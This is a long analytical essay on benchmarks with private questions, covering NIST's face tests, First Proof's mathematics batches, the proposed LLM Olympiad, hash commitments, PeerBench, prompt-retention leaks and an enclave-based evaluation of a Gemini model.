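Mistakes in NIST's photo collection can change the test results, and only NIST can find them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes searches for people in a collection of 12 million mugshots. At first, Microsoft's program failed to put the right person among its top 50 candidates in 0.21% of searches, and NEC's in 0.25%. NIST looked at the failures and found that some photos carried the wrong identity, showed a face from the side or showed no face. When NIST left out the faulty photos it knew of, the miss rates fell to 0.09% for Microsoft and 0.08% for NEC.

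About two thirds of NEC's apparent misses therefore came from bad data, and the two programs switched places in the ranking. The new gap is only about 15 searches out of 154,549, so it could easily be chance. NIST published both sets of figures, but outsiders cannot tell whether it found all the faulty photos. Grother's slides still list identity errors, such as one person filed under two names, as a cause of high scores for supposedly different people.

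Outsiders can't repeat the test either, because NIST releases neither the hidden photos nor the software. NIST can repeat it exactly because it keeps the program it tested, and the agreement allows it to rerun old tests if it finds an error. An AI evaluator who tested a model through an endpoint may be unable to repeat the test a year later because the model is no longer available.

Developers do not disclose their training photos, so outsiders cannot check whether these include some of the people in the test. The program a developer submits also may not be a product on sale, so a police force that reads the results has to ask its supplier whether it is getting the version NIST tested.

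### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues cite the SAT and NIST's face recognition tests as evidence that people can trust a benchmark with hidden questions if its design is published. They argue that if the design were hidden too, outsiders could not tell whether a supposed test of general intelligence mostly measures coding, and the owner could more easily favour paying customers. They think the questions should be private and change regularly, and that the owner should restrict who gets them.

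The SAT and NIST are less secretive in some respects than Truong and colleagues' proposal, which would also hide the rules for marking answers and combining the marks into a score, because developers can optimise for a known formula. NIST publishes its accuracy measures, and New York's law requires companies to file their rules for converting marks into scores, with an explanation. Truong and colleagues' account of the SAT also leaves out the disclosure of used tests, which is how Lowen's error came to light. The SAT is therefore better evidence for hiding questions before a test than for hiding them permanently.

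### When uncertainty discourages gaming

Truong and colleagues argue for secrecy using economic models in which an evaluator sets a test and a developer then decides where to spend its effort. In one of these, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), the evaluator measures several things and hides how much each one counts.

Suppose a benchmark covers coding and writing, and a developer has ten units of effort, each of which raises its score in one subject by a point. If the developer knows that coding counts for 70%, it will put all its effort into coding and gain seven points overall. Now suppose the benchmark's owner says only that one subject counts for 70% and the other for 30%, with each equally likely to be the one that counts for more.

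| Where the effort goes | Gain if coding counts for 70% | Gain if coding counts for 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on coding | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Half on each | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average gain is the same, but splitting the effort removes the risk, so a cautious developer will improve both subjects. Publishing equal weights would not have this effect, because the developer would gain five points however it divided its effort.

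The result depends on the developer being *risk-averse*, meaning that it prefers a certain five points to a gamble with the same average. AI developers may not be. If most of the publicity goes to the model in first place, a company that needs seven points to get there should gamble on coding. The weights also have to stay secret after the first score is published. If a developer knows from its own tests that its model scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, it can work out from an overall score of 74 that coding counts for 70%. To prevent this, the owner would have to draw new weights for every round, and scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

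Another model, by Braverman and Garg (2020), covers people who can spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result from a classifier. They showed that the best balance between accuracy and this spending requires some randomness in the classifier. Truong and colleagues compare this to a hidden test whose questions change, so the same AI model may score differently on two attempts. But randomness makes the scores less precise for everyone who uses them. A developer can also reduce its uncertainty by writing thousands of practice questions to the published design, as companies did with ARC-AGI-style puzzles.

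Truong and colleagues acknowledge that results from other models count against secrecy. In one, secrecy makes the evaluation less accurate because the evaluator does not know what the people being tested believe about the rules. In another, people who can share information work out a hidden rule better than people who can't. The AI equivalent would be several developers pooling their scores to infer what is in a private test.

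How much a benchmark's owner should disclose also depends on whether developers' preparation improves the model or only raises its score. If practice for a medical benchmark makes a model better at medicine, the owner has good reason to tell developers what the benchmark covers. Keeping them uncertain about the test is more useful when practice would only raise the score.

### Students forget questions, but endpoints can log them

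The comparison with the SAT is limited because, as Truong and colleagues point out, students forget most of the questions, while a model endpoint can store them all. Students could still recover much of a test by cooperating. If 200 students each remembered three random questions from a test of 100, the chance that none of them remembered a given question would be only about 1 in 400 (0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). But they would have to organise this and break the rules, and any one of them could report it, whereas an endpoint's operator may collect the questions just by keeping ordinary logs. Outsiders can't check what the operator does with those logs, including whether it trains on them.

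The people who take the SAT also change every year, while a few AI companies repeatedly test new models on the same benchmark. A leaked question can therefore help a company for years. On its private SEAL leaderboards, Scale AI tries to prevent this by blocking models that may have been exposed to the prompts through an endpoint. If an owner applied such a rule strictly, each developer of closed models could use a given set of questions only once, and the owner would need a new set for that developer's next model. The owner would then face the cost that the College Board complained about in New York.

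NIST's method avoids the logging problem, so it is the better precedent for keeping a test secret over many years. But an AI evaluator can copy it only for models that run on the evaluator's own computers.

### M-GATE and the private sentences

M-GATE is a recent benchmark with hidden questions and a published design. It tests how well models know 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe the method in detail, report results for 53 models, and release example items, none of which count towards the scores.

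In one task, models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences around features that English lacks, checked each other's work and kept those that were hardest for leading models. In the other task, a model translates an English text into another language and back. Three AI judges from different companies compare the result with the original. Burkert and colleagues checked the judges against professional human annotators.

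The published design lets outsiders criticise the method without seeing the items. They can point out, for example, that a model could make an error when translating out of English and undo it when translating back, a known weakness of round-trip translation. They can also ask who receives the texts. If the judges run on their developers' servers, all three developers receive the original English text whenever M-GATE tests any model, even one with published weights. This may do little harm in the translation task, because the texts come without a reference translation to memorise. The grammar sentences are more sensitive, because a company that logged them could pay linguists to mark them.

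The grammar results are harder to assess. Burkert and colleagues use a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the best model scored 0.36. If half the sentences were correct and the model rejected correct sentences as often as it accepted incorrect ones, it would be right about 68% of the time. Models may be this weak at spotting errors, but some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Selecting sentences that models get wrong tends to select ones with wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these the linguists' checks removed.

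Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the items private makes the results harder to reproduce. They also acknowledge that they used judgment in choosing languages with a settled standard, and that some verdicts in Quechua and Guarani may be disputable because the dialects vary. A Quechua speaker can read the criteria and examples but cannot look up a scored sentence and challenge the verdict, as Lowen did with question 44.

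## Questions sealed until the test and then released, in First Proof and the LLM Olympiad proposal

A benchmark's owner can keep the items secret until the test is over and then publish them, so that developers cannot prepare for them but auditors can still read them. The College Board does this with some of its SAT papers. In 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI models this way in a project called First Proof, and Cruz and Aji proposed the LLM Olympiad, a broader contest for language models that would work similarly.

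### First Proof's first ten questions

On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proofs of about five pages or less, and had never put these online or presented them in a talk. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they posted the proofs on the project's website in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system before the mathematicians released readable proofs on 13 February. Daniel Spielman, one of the eleven, told Scientific American that people at AI companies had written almost all the papers about using language models, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

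The secrecy was incomplete because the organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI over the preceding weeks. They turned off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. OpenAI, which later took part, had therefore probably stored some of the questions before the public saw them, though this doesn't show that anyone there looked at them.

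Parts of the answers were also online. Martin Hairer had once posted a rough sketch of his proof for question 1 on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a complete proof. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. The best AI answer to question 10 was better than the author's own, but its main idea was already in a 2016 paper. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models got only questions 9 and 10 right in the organisers' own tests.

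### What the lack of run rules left unclear

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to five because the proof for question 2 now looked wrong.

Even if the five proofs are right, it is hard to say what produced them. OpenAI was still training the model that week, so the answers came from different versions of it. It solved questions 9 and 10 first, later question 6, and question 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and asked the model to clarify some proofs after hearing from experts. For some questions they picked the best of "a few attempts". If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, someone who can recognise a correct proof will get one from five attempts 67% of the time.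 OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like".

Other entrants had similar problems. Scientific American reports that the rules excluded mathematical help from humans, but that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with a model. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, counted two questions as solved, subject to an audit, and advised others that one prompt isn't enough. In March, Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, counted eight questions that AI companies had at least partly solved. The organisers had no formal grading process, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some answers nearly impossible to vet.

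Because the questions and many of the attempted proofs were public, outsiders could keep checking the proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two proofs of question 7 by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's maths system. It classes one as valid and the other as invalid because the latter contains a well-hidden error that GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting.

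### How First Proof changed its rules

The organisers set up a foundation and ran two more batches the same year.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions published | 5 February | 10 June | 14 October |
| Human proofs published | 13 February | 10 June | 14 October |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
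| Systems | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Grading | Online discussion | 2 or 3 referees per answer | 2 or 3 referees per answer |
| Best result | No formal grades | 6 or 7 | 9 |

In its first batch, First Proof hid only the proofs, so participants had a week to work on the questions. In the later batches it hid the questions too, until it had tested and graded every system. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which each team handed over a program that could call only publicly available models. First Proof ran each program on a rented machine for up to 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only corrections so simple that nobody would have to check them.

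The foundation also tightened its secrecy. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that promised to keep no data. GPT-5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers left it out of their preliminary tests.

ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses GPT-5.5 Pro and a few other models, won the second batch. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six correct answers. First Proof's press release for the third batch (2026) implies seven, since it describes ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October as two more than before. Running ProofCouncil on the second batch cost $3,186, while prompting GPT-5.5 Pro once per problem cost $117.

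First Proof published the AI answers, referee reports, code and logs, so readers can find weaknesses in the test. ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because its calls to OpenAI's endpoint kept timing out. According to a footnote, GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, so the two systems may not have had the same chance. The team behind Momus, a Princeton scaffold, said a technical fault had corrupted its run.

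Sealing the questions also did not stop the systems from using published methods. Three systems solved problem 2, all by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem. Some copied his terminology and labels without crediting him. Whether this is contamination or ordinary use of the literature depends on the test's purpose. A mathematician who wants a lemma proved may not mind, but the result is weaker evidence that the systems can find new methods.

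In October the systems' results ranged widely. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind them, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores:

| System | Main model | Web search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with one prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
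| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, with published weights | – | 0 |

Three of these systems used GPT-6 Astra and got four, seven and nine answers right, so the scaffold made a large difference. First Proof had introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and Siege abstained on five problems. The results therefore compare whole systems with different tools and strategies, and are little help in judging which underlying model is best.

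### The LLM Olympiad step by step

Cruz and Aji published their proposal in March 2026, between First Proof's first two batches. They argue that no existing format consistently combines secrecy during the test, a standard method and a later audit. Some contests for language software already reveal their test data only during the evaluation, but participants know the type of task months ahead. The Olympiad would hide that too:

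1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input and output formats, the limits and the scoring policy. One example allows 30 seconds and 1,000 characters of output per item.
2. They invite the public to propose tasks. Each proposal has to say how to score the task and why its data is fresh. People who set tasks normally may not enter a model in the same round.
3. A small committee chooses the tasks, looks for loopholes and checks for overlap with existing material. It then seals the tasks in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
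4. Participants submit their models before anyone reveals a task, and may not change them afterwards. This *submission freeze* would have stopped OpenAI from training its model during the test, and a limit of one entry would stop a company from choosing among 27 private variants.
5. The organisers run all the entries through one harness, with rules fixed in advance for retries, timeouts and randomness.
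6. They score the entries and publish the results for each task. If they find a bug in the scoring, they disclose it, fix it and run every entry again.
7. Two to four weeks after the results, they release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

The Olympiad would have two tracks. In the model track, organisers would test a model with almost no tools or scaffold. In the system track, participants could add both, but every tool call would go through a gateway that the organisers control and log. This would have separated GPT-6 Astra's result from ProofCouncil's.

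Participants whose models have published weights hand over a package that the organisers run. For a model reached through an endpoint, the developer states its version and promises not to change it. Cruz and Aji would report results for the two kinds of model separately, and make their strongest claims only for models that the organisers run. Judging by First Proof, where the only entry with published weights solved nothing, the most reliable results would then be for the weaker models.

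The proposal includes no results. Cruz and Aji outline a pilot with five to ten tasks and 1,000 to 5,000 items in total, scheduled to take 15 to 22 weeks. One of their criteria for success is that an independent group can reproduce some of the scores. First Proof's later batches tested several of the same ideas, but only in mathematics, and each team could use its own scaffold.

### How a hash commitment works

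A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the organisers publish the fingerprint before the test and the file afterwards, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

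A published hash protects a long proof well, but it does not hide a short answer. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, an outsider can hash A, B, C and D and see which result matches. Even a 12-digit number is not safe. The answer to one of FrontierMath's public problems, as originally worded, was 281,718,171,540. There are a trillion whole numbers with up to 12 digits, and a single graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes.

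To prevent this, the organisers can add a *salt*, a random string that they keep secret until the release:

commitment = hash(salt + answer)

An outsider now has to guess the salt as well as the answer. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years. Each answer needs its own salt, because if several answers shared one, the organisers would expose the others to guessing when they revealed it for the first.

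In Cruz and Aji's version, the organisers hash an encrypted archive, so the secret key makes a separate salt unnecessary. They should commit to the key too, because some ciphers let a dishonest person prepare an archive that decrypts to different contents under different keys.

A *hash tree* lets an owner publish a single fingerprint for a whole benchmark and later reveal one item while keeping the others secret. Suppose the benchmark has 1,024 items. The owner hashes each item with its own salt, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. Pairing and hashing again leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one hash is left, the *root*, which the owner publishes.

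To prove later that item 1 belonged to the set, the owner reveals the item, its salt and ten other hashes: the hash of item 2, the combined hash of items 3 and 4, the combined hash of items 5 to 8, and so on up to items 513 to 1,024. Anyone can hash the item with its salt, combine the result with the ten hashes in order, and check that the final hash matches the published root. The ten hashes take 320 bytes and do not reveal any of the other 1,023 items. The owner of a test like FrontierMath could show an auditor 50 randomly drawn problems this way, and the auditor could confirm that each one came from the original list.

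A commitment proves only that someone had this exact file when they published the hash. It doesn't rule out wrong answers, a leak by an insider, or questions written to suit a favoured model. The organisers could also commit to several sets of questions and open only the most convenient one, unless they have to announce every commitment in advance. Outsiders need logs or a rerun to check that the harness used the committed items. The organisers should post the hash somewhere they cannot edit later, so that outsiders can verify its date.

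In First Proof's first batch, anyone who saved a copy of the encrypted files on 5 February could use it as a commitment, to check later that the organisers had not changed the contents. Participants can use the same technique to show that they finished a proof before the organisers released theirs.

### Small tests and the cost of new questions

With ten problems, First Proof can distinguish a very strong system from a very weak one, but it can't distinguish between two good ones. If ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra were equally good and their results differed on only two problems, ProofCouncil would win both by chance a quarter of the time. Even Humanize's score of zero leaves some doubt, since a system that can solve a quarter of such problems would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

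The Olympiad would have many more items but only a few types of task. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 15 points across task types. With eight types, the average gap has a standard error of 15 / √8, or 5.3 points, however many items each type has. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the choice of tasks could decide the ranking. To reduce this risk, they would take task proposals from the public, require the tasks to test a range of abilities and publish the score for each task. They also advise readers to treat the overall ranking as a snapshot.

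Every round also needs new questions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. In the second batch, Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors settled problem 7 in a few hours, while Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on problem 6 for four or five months. First Proof adds little to this work because mathematicians were doing it anyway, but contributors must keep their results unpublished until the test. First Proof also needs about 30 referees per batch.

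The Olympiad would have to attract thousands of items without such a ready supply. Cruz and Aji suggest rewarding task writers with public credit, awards and a citable publication, but concede that recruiting them for an untried event will be hard. They intend the Olympiad as an occasional supplement to ordinary benchmarks and would keep a small bank of unreleased items for later rounds.

New questions also make progress harder to measure. ProofCouncil's score rose from six or seven correct answers to nine between June and October, but the problems were different and the page limit for the human proofs had risen from eight to 12. First Proof could check whether higher scores come from better systems or easier problems by running a system from the previous batch on the new one.

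Some mathematical tests don't need secrecy because they use questions that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 public, open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none. There is no answer key to leak, although the literature may contain useful partial results. But this method works only where a computer can check an answer that no human knows yet, and a test this hard does little to distinguish between weaker systems.

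### Choices that the organisers make in secret

Organisers can bias a test before they seal it. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives an extreme example in which two models can each solve half of all tasks of some kind, but the organisers keep only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails. Model A then scores 100% and model B scores 0%. A commitment made after this selection would still be valid.

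First Proof's preliminary tests carried a mild version of this risk. The organisers tried the problems for the second batch on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved none of the final ten. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other three systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not tried. The bias was probably small, because the organisers dropped only two problems at this stage, both because their answers followed quickly from published work. Readers can consider this bias only because First Proof disclosed which models it had used.

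Money is another possible source of bias. First Proof accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. It spends the donations on the problems and the grading, not on pay for its editors or directors. Cruz and Aji would add rules on conflicts of interest and divide the work among separate groups, so that the people who choose the tasks do not also run the models and write the report.

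Outsiders can look for biased choices and wrong answer keys once the tasks are released, but by then the organisers have already announced the results. In the Olympiad, the leaderboard would come out two to four weeks before the tasks. If an audit changed the ranking, many people would already have read the old one. First Proof now releases everything together, which at least lets critics respond on the same day.

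### Endpoints and tasks that cannot be released

Publishing the questions after one use solves part of the endpoint problem. OpenAI may have logged First Proof's problems in October, but they were public within two weeks and First Proof will not use them again. A company could gain an advantage only during the test itself, for instance by changing the model or sending the questions to human experts.

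First Proof lowers this risk by allowing only publicly available models, and calls the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", but its logs cannot show what happened on the company's servers. Cruz and Aji propose that the harness repeat some questions during the run. If an endpoint first converts 3/4 to 75% and later to 0.75%, something may have changed, but ordinary randomness could also explain the difference. A change that improved the answers to other questions might go unnoticed. Cruz and Aji accept that a developer's promise not to change an endpoint is no technical guarantee. Running the model in an enclave could give stronger evidence of which software produced the answers.

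Some tasks are too dangerous to publish even after the test. A test of whether a model can plan an attack on a computer network, for example, may contain a working method. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of sensitive tasks, removing some details, or first warning those who can fix the weakness. A delay works for a software flaw that someone can repair, but does little for instructions on making a biological weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades. The owner of such a test could show a random sample to a trusted auditor, with a hash tree to prove that the items came from the test, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's word.

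### PeerBench and continuous replacement

The Olympiad tests all its entrants in one round, so a developer that releases a model just afterwards may have to wait months for a score. The 2025 paper *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a platform that would continuously replace its tests, and describes a prototype.

A contributor writes a private test with a scoring program and submits a commitment to both. The test then goes to all the models registered at that moment, and at least three reviewers judge its quality after seeing small random portions of it. The test joins a pool of live tests, and when a new one comes in, the platform retires an old one and publishes its questions, the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. Anyone can compare these with the original commitment, and contributors who cheat can lose a deposit.

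A newly released model can get a score at once, but this weakens the secrecy of the tests. Suppose the pool holds 100 tests and the platform replaces one a day. If a company enters a second model 30 days after its first, its endpoint has already received all 100 tests in the pool, because the platform also sent the first model every test added since. The second model's score will include some of these tests until the platform has retired them all, which takes another 100 days. The alternative is to test all registered models together at fixed times and then discard the questions, much as in the Olympiad. PeerBench would eventually offer both methods, but the prototype gives priority to immediate scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* acknowledges that the fairest test would use secret questions written before the models came out, give them to every model at the same time, and never reuse them,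 but it calls this extremely demanding for test writers.

PeerBench also gives some tests more weight than others:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

Quality is the reviewers' average rating of a test, from −1 to 2, and reputation belongs to the contributor. If a newcomer with no reputation contributes a test that gets the top rating, its weight is 1.4. If a contributor with a reputation of 200 submits a test rated 0, its weight is 0.6, so a mediocre test by an established contributor counts more than 40% as much as an excellent one by a newcomer. The formula is provisional, but it shows how the platform's rules could affect a ranking.

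Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews of the same test. Someone who alone notices a wrong answer key, as Daniel Lowen did with the PSAT's pyramids, would therefore have a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders can still catch the error once the test is published, but by then the test has already counted towards the models' scores.

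## Google DeepMind's test of a closed model with closed questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside groups had tested one of its closed models on questions that Google could not read. The groups could not see the model's weights either. Normally one side has to reveal its material to the other, because either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's endpoint or the developer hands over its model. Google and its partners instead put the questions and the model together in an *enclave*, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.

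### Promises not to keep the questions

Many companies that run models offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that this is only a policy. Customers, including auditors with private benchmarks, get no evidence that the company's software follows it.

The security company Dragos tested some of these promises from outside. Between July and November 2026, it sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Nobody could learn a key without reading the prompt that contained it, so any attempt to use one showed which prompt had leaked. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos found three breaches and several cases of ignored retention settings.

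The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three companies that host models, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts had the zero-retention setting. In the largest breach, the attacker took every prompt that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, apparently by copying the traffic as it arrived, which a promise to delete prompts afterwards can't prevent.

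A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

A provider may break a promise about customers' data without intending to. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice from the Chinese developer MiniMax, whose security monitoring had copied links from customers' requests, stored them and opened some of them. Some of the requests were supposed to have zero retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign that the prompts or answers themselves had reached outsiders.

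OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies, removed three of them after the report. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution.

These findings don't show that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic break their promises to evaluators. The method also can't confirm that a company kept its promises, because Dragos could only catch people who used the bait. A developer could quietly add a benchmark's questions to its training data without opening a link or trying a key.

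### How an enclave hides data from the machine's operator

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. If the data centre's staff read the memory while the enclave is running, they should get only scrambled data.

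The software inside the enclave can still read everything, and it could send the data out. Before uploading anything, a participant therefore needs to know exactly which software is running. Trask and colleagues describe how this works:

1. *Measurement*: As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
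2. *Attestation*: The chip signs a report that contains these hashes. The report also has to include a random number that the participant has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. *Reproducible builds*: Anyone can compile the public source code and get exactly the same files, and therefore the same hashes. Without this, a hash would show that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
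4. *Verification*: The participant compares the hashes in the report with the expected ones, and uploads its data only if they all match.

If someone changes the program to log every prompt, the program's hash changes, so the comparison fails and the evaluator withholds its test questions.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layer, the chip's firmware, because its source code is secret, so participants have to trust the manufacturer for that layer. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because every customer gets the same firmware, so a data centre cannot install a special version to spy on one customer.

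### The pilot step by step

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model now well behind the company's best. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, a program that manages the uploads and approvals. The first evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, which used items from the industry group MLCommons. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which wrote its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

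The MLCommons items came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give harmful answers to dangerous requests. Its prompts cover weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI used part of a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompt writers had worked under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its working groups.

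Trask and colleagues set out the following procedure for such a test:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first share a mock version of its model or benchmark, which the other uses to write and test its code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the items and the test code.
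5. Each side reviews the other's code. A side may black out secret passages if a program confirms that these use only functions from an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers would be allowed, for example, but opening a network connection would not.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

AVERI received the model's answers to the AILuminate prompts, and its staff judged them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

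Neither the technical report nor Google DeepMind's announcement gives any scores, or even the number of prompts, so the pilot gives no evidence of how safe Gemini is. The pilot was new because two organisations trusted an enclave with real secrets. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried an earlier version of the system with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, all already public.

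Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA, not from a measurement of the pilot. They say that the legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle. The model ran on a single NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the largest models, the protection would have to cover many chips and the connections between them, which the team has not yet tried.

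### What the evaluators had to trust Google for

The pilot did not fully meet its own standard for reviewing code. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code remained secret, and nobody could confirm that it used only permitted functions. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. The gap is important because the code that runs a model has to read the prompts. If the secret part had copied them to another computer, and no other layer had blocked the connection, the memory would still have been encrypted and the attestation still valid.

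The enclave's operating system is open source, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce the hash themselves and have to compare the one in the attestation with a published value. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. That is reassuring for, say, a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company with no interest in its records. But AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google, which owned the cloud, wrote the secret code and verified the attestation. The enclave still makes an accidental leak, such as a forgotten log file, much less likely. A deliberate leak would probably require Google's staff to subvert a security product that the company sells to others.

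A run on another company's cloud would be more convincing, at least if that company also verified the attestation. If enclaves work as claimed, they should protect Google's weights there as well as they protected AVERI's prompts on Google's machines. An outside check of the set-up would also help, because the participants wrote the technical report themselves, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

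### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers and criminals found ways around enclaves in 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the encrypted connections that people use to reach enclaves. In a *relay attack*, the user checks the attestation of a genuine enclave, but an attacker diverts the connection to a compromised machine. The user then unknowingly encrypts the data for that machine. The attack works because an attestation identifies the server's software but not its location.

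Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Trask and colleagues also rely on such a tie. Their enclave creates a new public key when it starts and includes it in the signed report, so participants can encrypt their data for that enclave. It is unclear whether a relay attack would have worked against the pilot.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another attack, in which someone who controls the server and has fitted a device to its memory can feed old encrypted data back to an enclave. The pilot used Intel TDX to protect memory. Few people outside a data centre could carry out such an attack, but the evaluators needed protection from the company that ran the data centre.

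Ordinary software bugs have caused breaches. In early November, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that runs models in enclaves. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces this to a flaw in an open-source program inside the enclave, which NEAR AI had set up without an administrator password. The attestation would have correctly identified this program even with the flaw in it.

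Miller also describes a breach at Phala, another company that runs models only in enclaves. The server involved was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and Miller thinks an enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

### The name "double-blind"

Google and its partners call the pilot a "double-blind" evaluation, but "mutual secrecy", a phrase that Trask and colleagues also use, describes it better because each side kept its property secret from the other. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their expectations cannot influence the result. In the pilot, AVERI's staff knew whose model had written the answers they were judging, and Google knew that a test was coming and who would run it.

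The difference could affect scores, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes some judgment and graders may be stricter with a company they distrust. AVERI could avoid this by mixing answers from several models and removing the names, much as First Proof's referees graded proofs without knowing which system had written them.

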